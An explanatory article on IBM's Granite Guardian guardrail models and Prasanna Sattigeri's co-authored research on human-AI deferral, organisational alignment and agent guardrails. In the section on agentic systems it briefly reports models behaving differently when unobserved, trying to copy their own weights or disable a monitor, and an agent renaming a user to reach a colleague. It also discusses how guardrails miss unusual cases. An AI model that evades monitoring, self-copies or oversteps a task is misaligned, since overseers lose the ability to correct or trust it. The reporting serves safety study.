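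Whether Granite Guardian outperforms Llama Guard depends on the dataset. Granite Guardian had the higher F1 score on four, including ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages. The other three take at least some of their prompts from HH-RLHF, the source of Granite Guardian's training prompts. Padhi and colleagues say they favoured test data unlike the training data, but these three datasets fit that description less well. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the best Llama Guard model led by 0.792 to 0.745, and on harmful responses in XSTest, a test for over-cautious models, by 0.908 to 0.849.

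The Granite Guardian paper also reports that the model caught every jailbreak prompt in ToxicChat when the risk was set to jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). A detector that flagged every message would do the same, so this figure means little without the false positive rate.

On groundedness, Granite Guardian had an average AUC of 0.854 over nine datasets, second to the 0.873 of MiniCheck, a specialist model that splits an answer into separate facts and checks each one. This is a good result, because Granite Guardian assesses the whole answer at once and handles many other tasks. But another specialist, WeCheck, scored 0.850 with 0.4 billion parameters, a twentieth of Granite Guardian's size. The nine datasets consist of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, so they only indirectly test how well the models check answers drawn from retrieved documents.

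### False alarms when harm is rare

Granite Guardian's 8-billion-parameter model caught 68% of harmful text (a recall of 0.68) while wrongly flagging about 10% of harmless text. The share of flagged text that is actually harmful depends heavily on how common harmful text is. If a service received 100,000 prompts and 1% of them were harmful, then at these rates the model would catch about 680 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 9,900 harmless ones, so about 6% of the flagged prompts would be harmful.

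| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,580 | 89,420 | 100,000 |

Only 680 of the 10,580 flags, or about 6%, are correct. In the test datasets, where roughly 41% of items are harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would make about 82% of flags correct. The difference comes entirely from the share of texts that are harmful.

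These figures are rough for any real service. The recall of 0.68 comes from pooled prompts and responses and may differ for prompts alone. The tests also include harmless items chosen because they resemble harmful ones, and these are probably less common in everyday traffic. Still, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7% for half the flags to be right at this recall.

Raising the threshold would reduce wrong flags but miss more harmful prompts than the 320 in the table. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag does. If it adds a message to a sample that staff review, 94 wrong flags in every 100 may be tolerable. But if it blocks the user, this service would turn away one harmless prompt in ten at the current threshold.

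### Versions up to 4.1

Granite Guardian was first released on 21 October 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* (2024). Versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 followed. Version 4.1 came out in April 2026 and appears to be the newest. IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* describes it as a direct replacement for 3.3. IBM released Granite 4.2 language models later in 2026, but IBM Research's announcement, *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*, includes no new Guardian, and IBM's Granite page still offered 4.1 in August.

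The model card for IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the current version, compares it with its predecessors. Harm scores are F1 and the rest are balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how well Granite Guardian judges whether another model's response follows instructions from IFEval. These instructions have requirements that are easy to verify, such as putting the whole response in quotation marks.

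| Version | Harm | Groundedness | Tool-call errors | User-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 8B | 0.79 | 0.709 | 0.64 | – |
| 3.2, 5B | 0.78 | 0.665 | 0.61 | – |
| 3.3, 8B | 0.81 | 0.761 | 0.74 | 0.458 |
| 3.3, with reasoning | 0.79 | 0.765 | 0.71 | 0.404 |
| 4.1, 8B | 0.79 | 0.760 | 0.79 | 0.844 |
| 4.1, with reasoning | 0.78 | 0.764 | 0.78 | 0.827 |

Harm detection has hardly changed since version 3.1. Groundedness detection improved by about five points by version 3.3 but no further in 4.1. The recent progress is in judging tool calls and, above all, user-written criteria, on which 3.3 did worse than guessing. Version 3.3 may have done badly partly because it confused two meanings of "yes". For a risk such as profanity, "yes" means that something is wrong, while for a requirement such as "each line starts with a capital letter" it means that the text is fine. A model trained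 mostly on risks could easily mix these up. Training matters too, since the ordinary Granite 4.1 language model scored only 0.569 when prompted to do the same task.

Having the model write out its reasoning raised the groundedness score by only 0.004 in both versions and lowered every other score in the table. It also takes longer. IBM warns in the model card that the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. The reasoning can help a reviewer find an error, as in the Warhol example, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

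The 3.2 row conflicts with an earlier claim by IBM Research. The team made that version by removing layers from an 8-billion-parameter model, which IBM Research said sped it up 1.4 times "without any loss in accuracy". In the later model card, version 3.2 scores 0.01 lower than 3.1 on harm but 0.044 lower on groundedness.

Groundedness scores also vary widely across the eleven datasets behind the averages. Version 4.1 scores 0.889 on Reveal but 0.603 on ExpertQA, where no version has scored above 0.61. On CNN news summaries it scores 0.598, down from 0.669 in version 3.3. A company whose documents resemble ExpertQA or the CNN summaries would have a detector only a little better than guessing, so it would need to test the detector on its own documents.

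IBM also tested version 4.1 on choosing the best of several candidate answers to problems in mathematics, coding and instruction following. It scored 70.3 overall, compared with 68.7 for the best rival, a model with 27 billion parameters. Choosing the best answer every time would have scored 81.5.

### Tests by outsiders

IBM ran all the comparisons so far. The main outside test is GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets that researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre put together. Five of the datasets were new, and some are in French, German, Italian or Spanish. In 2025, IBM Research reported that the top four Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86% on the public leaderboard. Models from Nvidia and Meta, the only other companies in the top ten, scored between 76% and 82%.

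The lead of about four points is better evidence than IBM's own tests because outsiders chose the datasets. But the comparison is old, which limits its use for judging current rivals, and a single average over 40 datasets doesn't show how the models did in each language. Sattigeri was struck by the multilingual results. "We trained Granite Guardian on English data only," he said, and he credited the results to the underlying Granite language model, which already handled several languages well. That explanation is plausible, but the four added languages are all widely used in Western Europe, so the results are little evidence of how well the models work in Hindi or Swahili.

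In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a newer guardrail model, and claimed state-of-the-art results on prompts and responses in English, Chinese and other languages (Qwen, 2025). Qwen3Guard outputs a risk level and a category, whereas Granite Guardian outputs yes or no. IBM likewise claims in its model card that Granite Guardian outperforms other open-source models of its kind. Each developer chose the tests behind its claim.

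Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guardrail models. Its exploratory comparison covered specialist classifiers, commercial moderation services and two general-purpose models prompted to act as classifiers. Nvidia, which makes guardrail models, partnered on the work, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

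According to IBM's documentation, as of October 2025 Granite Guardian had stayed in the top three on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for groundedness. This is consistent with the 2024 result, in which it came close to the specialist models but didn't beat the best of them.

### Limits in use

Some errors occur because the detector lacks context. Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that judging harm often requires knowing who wrote a text, why, and in what circumstances. They give "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as an example of a harmful prompt, though the person asking might be a thief or someone who has forgotten their own code. A developer may know some of this context, such as that all users are locksmiths or nurses, and could write it into a custom definition. IBM advises testing such definitions before relying on them.

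The labels are partly a matter of opinion too. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.89 for unethical behaviour in prompts down to 0.67 for jailbreaking in responses. The 18 annotators listed in the paper were all in the United States, eight of them in Florida. They varied in age, education and ethnicity, but people elsewhere may judge profanity or bias differently. The team adds that annotators had little incentive to work through the subcategories thoroughly.

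IBM still describes version 4.1 as trained and tested only on English, despite the GuardBench results. It also warns that attackers may be able to make the detector malfunction, and that using it outside the prescribed yes-or-no format can produce unreliable or harmful output.

Running an 8-billion-parameter model on every prompt and response adds computation and delay to each exchange. IBM recommends the main models for assessment, monitoring and spot checks. For tighter budgets, it offers a 38-million-parameter model that detects only hate, abuse and profanity. A team that wants to check the groundedness of every answer before a user sees it has to run the larger model or use a small specialized model such as WeCheck.

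## Sattigeri's stated views on deploying language models and agents

Sattigeri has published little under his name alone about what should happen after a guardrail model flags a risky answer. His most direct statement is in a slide deck on the US National Academies' website, where he asks what it takes to trust an AI system's decision "Other than that it is 99% accurate". In *Trustworthy AI*, he adds four questions: whether the system treats people fairly, whether they can easily understand it, whether anyone has tampered with it, and whether it can recognise its own limits.

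Four IBM toolkits listed at the end of the deck match these questions: AI Fairness 360, AI Explainability 360, Adversarial Robustness 360 and Uncertainty Quantification 360. The questions may therefore partly reflect what IBM had already built. The questions also don't replace a proper test of accuracy. The deck's running example is a classifier that looks for contamination by harmful algae. If 10 of 1,000 samples are contaminated, a classifier that labels every sample safe is easy to understand, free of tampering and 99% accurate, but it misses all ten contaminated samples.

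The deck's footers are dated from October 2021 to October 2022, but one slide cites a paper from April 2023, so he can't have finished the deck before then. The draft agenda for the National Academies' *Decadal Survey of Ocean Sciences for NSF* (2023) lists him on a panel about AI on 24 October 2023. He probably showed the slides there, since they mention algae. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2024 National Academy of Sciences talk, "Reliable AI-assisted Decision Making", which could be the same event with the wrong year or a separate one.

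His other statements are more general. On his homepage, Sattigeri says his current projects aim to develop "both theoretical frameworks and practical systems" that make language models reliable. His MIT-IBM profile describes applications that "demand constraints such as robustness, fairness and interpretability". The detailed proposals come from joint papers, and he is not the first author of any of those discussed below.

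### When should a model hand over to a person?

The slides describe two ways for people and AI to share decisions. In the one-way version, the AI system recommends an option and a person makes the final decision. In the two-way version, each side conveys its strengths, and whichever is better placed makes the decision.

Selective prediction, the slides' term for abstaining when confidence is low, is a step towards the second. In the slides' example, the classifier gives "contaminated" a probability of 0.55 and "not contaminated" 0.45, so an expert takes over. But the model's confidence doesn't measure the expert's accuracy. If experts do no better than chance on murky samples, handing those samples over wastes their time.

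Learning to defer takes the expert into account. A developer trains two things together: a classifier, m, and a rejector, r, which decides for each case whether the classifier or the person should answer. The aim is to minimise the average loss of the whole system:

system loss = average of [(1 − r) × loss from the classifier's answer + r × loss from the person's answer]

Here r is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 otherwise. In the slides, x is the classifier's input and z is the person's, because the two may have different information. An expert might know that a nearby beach closed yesterday.

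Training the two parts together can produce a classifier that would not be the best one by itself. Suppose half the samples are clear and half are murky, and the expert is right on 80% of the clear ones and 85% of the murky ones. The developer can choose between two classifiers.

| | Clear samples | Murky samples | Accuracy alone | Accuracy if the expert takes murky samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
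| Classifier 1 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Classifier 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 91.5% |

A developer who trained the classifier before adding the expert would choose classifier 1. Classifier 2 is useless on murky samples, but the expert handles those, and together they score four points higher.

In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, including Sattigeri and David Sontag, prove that finding the best pair is NP-hard, even for simple linear models and even when a perfect pair exists. This means no known method is fast on every large case. The paper gives an exact algorithm for moderately sized problems and an approximate training method for larger ones. Both need records of how people decided similar cases, so a rejector trained on one expert's decisions may hand the wrong cases to that person's replacement.

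In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, again including Sattigeri and Sontag, teach people when to rely on an AI system, whereas learning to defer leaves that choice to software. Their method searches past cases for groups of similar examples where people trusted the system too much or too little. A language model describes each group in plain words, and new users practise on examples from it and get feedback. In the team's user studies, this training made people more accurate at spotting traffic lights in road images but helped much less with question answering, so a company can't assume that a short course will fix overreliance on a chatbot.

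### Rules for a conversation

A chatbot can also fail a user without saying anything false. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation generally follow four maxims: give the right amount of information (quantity), be truthful (quality), stay on the subject (relevance) and be clear (manner). *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024), on which Sattigeri is third of six authors, applies these maxims to AI systems and adds two more, benevolence and transparency. Benevolence concerns harmful content, both what the model writes and what it engages with. Transparency means being open about the limits of the model's knowledge and abilities.

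In Sattigeri and Liao's launch post for Uncertainty Quantification 360, a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy, which breaks the maxim of quality. A chatbot that gave the right time somewhere in a list of every branch's hours would break the maxim of quantity. One that had no access to holiday hours would break the maxim of transparency if it gave the usual time on a public holiday without disclosing that limitation. In that case, a warning would have been enough to prompt the patient to call the pharmacy.

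The maxims cover more than a detector typically checks. Granite Guardian's original ten risks overlap with quality, relevance and benevolence, but none covers an answer that is too long or badly organised, so a developer would have to write custom definitions for those problems. The maxims can also conflict. For example, a full answer to a question about poisons satisfies quantity but may violate benevolence. The paper reports that language models prioritise some principles over others, and that this affects how accurately they interpret the maxims. A developer who uses one language model to judge whether another follows the maxims should therefore first check which principles the judging model prioritises.

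### An organisation's own rules

Companies that develop language models mostly train them to behave in ways that nearly everyone wants. A bank or hospital also has its own rules, and *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for it to build these into a model. The paper's example is a company's internal chatbot, which has to follow the company's business conduct guidelines. The 19 authors, including Sattigeri, are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

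The process has three components. Framers turn the written policy into material a model can learn from, such as questions with correct answers and realistic situations. Instructors use this material to tune the model and to balance conflicting requirements. Auditors then test the result, partly by red-teaming, which means trying to make the model break the rules.

For example, a rule might bar employees from accepting gifts worth more than $50 from suppliers. The Framers might produce a question about a $200 concert ticket, along with the right answer and the clause that supports it. The Instructors train the chatbot on many such examples. The Auditors might then ask about four $50 tickets from the same supplier, to see whether the chatbot has learned the rule's purpose or only the dollar limit. If it fails, the team can write more examples and train it again.

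Instead of tuning the model, a company could put the gift rule into a custom definition for a guardrail model. The definition is quicker to change when the limit rises to $75. But this kind of guardrail can only flag bad answers and can't teach the chatbot to give good ones, as tuning can. Alignment Studio relies more on changing the model itself than the other proposals here, so these papers as a group are not an argument for leaving models unchanged and adding checks around them.

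### Agents as systems

An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by sending email or running code. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that developers study the model too much and the whole system of agents, people and software too little. As a result, they say, the field underestimates both what agents can do and how risky they are. Sattigeri is the tenth of the paper's fourteen authors.

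The argument starts from a definition. A system has functional agency if it meets three conditions:

- It generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how actions relate to outcomes.
- It adapts when that relationship changes, so that it keeps up or improves its performance.

This is a matter of degree and doesn't require consciousness or goals of the system's own. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt. If someone connected the heating backwards, it would keep heating a hot room. A self-driving car qualifies because it models how steering and braking change its position and adjusts to conditions. The paper ranks a language model lower than the car on the second condition because the model has learned correlations between prompts and responses, not what its own actions cause.

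A language model with tools can run a command, read the error message and try something else. This gives it information about what its actions cause, even though nobody has changed the model. Other agents can add to this by checking its work or passing on what they have observed. Miehling and colleagues conclude that a system can show causal reasoning, and some awareness of its own thinking, that its separate parts lack. If so, testing each model alone would miss abilities that appear only in use.

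Their evidence for the danger is mixed. They cite experiments in which Anthropic's Claude behaved differently with and without oversight, and others in which models tried to copy their own weights or disable a monitoring mechanism. These results are worrying, but they mostly concern a single model in an artificial test, so they do little to show that risk emerges from interaction. A smaller incident supports their argument better. An agent in a simulated workplace couldn't find the colleague it needed to contact, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Without the renaming tool, the same model could only have written a wrong sentence.

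The paper describes agents as significantly limited on long tasks. This is now out of date, since agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their improvement makes the paper's concern more pressing. Miehling and colleagues don't claim that a systems theory would solve current risks at once, and say they aren't necessarily in favour of building more agentic systems.

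### Checking a plan before the agent acts

Some actions, such as deleting a database, are hard to undo, so there is reason to check an agent's plan before it starts. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail called Safiron to do this, which they describe in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*. Sattigeri is second from last in the author list.

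Agents write plans in many formats, so an adapter first converts each plan into a standard format. A small guardian model then decides whether the plan is risky, names the type of risk and explains its verdict, according to the summary in *HASTE* (2026), a later paper on defending agents. For example, if an agent plans to email a salary file to an outside address, the guardian should stop it before the file is sent.

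Real examples of dangerous plans are scarce, so the team generated their own with a system called AuraGen. *DRAFT* (2026), another paper on agent safety, describes its three steps. AuraGen writes harmless sequences of actions, inserts risks of a chosen category and difficulty, and filters out poor examples with an automated reward model. Because the developers choose each risk, they know the correct label and can test the guardian separately on every category. Safiron, the team's guardian, beat the models they compared it with on Pre-Exec Bench. The team built that benchmark for the purpose, just as Granite Guardian's developers at IBM chose its early tests.

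Other guardrails, such as TS-Guard (described in *HASTE*), check every tool call as it happens. Checking each step gives more chances to catch a mistake but also to raise a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 20-step task is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Checking the plan once avoids this build-up, but it can't cover what the agent meets later, such as hidden instructions in a web page the agent opens at step 12.

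*S³* (2026) sorts existing methods for defending agents into those that work before, during and after execution, and combines them. For an agent that reads material from strangers, this seems a better design than relying on Safiron alone.

### What outside checks miss

All this work assumes that reliability comes from the system around a model as well as from its training. One objection is that a check misses what its makers didn't build it to detect. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), by a different group, notes that nobody can list every unsafe prompt by hand. AuraGen has a similar problem because its developers specify the categories of risk in advance.

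The checks may also fail on the same cases as the model. Suppose a model's training leads it to refuse 950 of 1,000 harmful requests. A guardrail that catches 70% of harmful text would catch 35 of the remaining 50 if its mistakes were unrelated to the model's. But those 50 got past the model because something about them was unusual, which may make them harder for the guardrail to catch too. If it catches only 40% of them, 30 get through instead of 15. Granite Guardian started out as a Granite language model, so shared weaknesses are a particular concern when it guards another Granite model.

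Miehling and colleagues expect bad behaviour by agents to become "increasingly difficult to detect and control", and their first example is a model that behaves well while someone is monitoring it. A guardrail trained on ordinary mistakes may do poorly against such a model, which makes the objection harder to answer.

The best available reply is that developers can change guardrails quickly. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* notes that they can update a guardrail without retraining the main model, and recommends synthetic data to cover cases not yet seen in use. AuraGen applies the same idea to agents. This helps once someone has thought of a risk or been harmed by it, but it doesn't protect the first person harmed by an unforeseen one.

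The objection shows that outside checks can't make an unreliable model safe, but they can still help. Even in the pessimistic case above, the guardrail stops 20 harmful requests that training missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many harmless requests it blocks. Where a mistake would be irreversible, it is sensible to require a person's approval as well. Miehling and colleagues give people that role in their description of an agentic system.

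### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Sattigeri's homepage, CV and slides contain no position on how governments should regulate AI or whether it could cause a catastrophe. He has given talks with related titles, including "Generative AI and Safety" in 2023 and "LLM Governance and Alignment" in 2024, and he moderated a panel on trusted AI at AI World's *making artificial intelligence trustworthy seminar*. The titles don't show what he argued. "Governance" could mean public law or a company's control over its own models, the latter being the subject of *Alignment Studio*.

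He is also one of 66 authors of *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), which reviews AI laws and policies, proposes guidelines for trustworthy models and introduces a benchmark for testing them. Because it has so many authors, the paper is weak evidence of any one author's view of a particular law.

The same caution applies to the passages on self-copying and disabled oversight in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. He is a named author of the paper, which treats such behaviour as a serious concern, but the passages don't show how likely he thinks a disaster is or what he would want a government to do about it. The harms he has described in his own words are more immediate, such as the danger to sepsis patients in the 2021 launch post.
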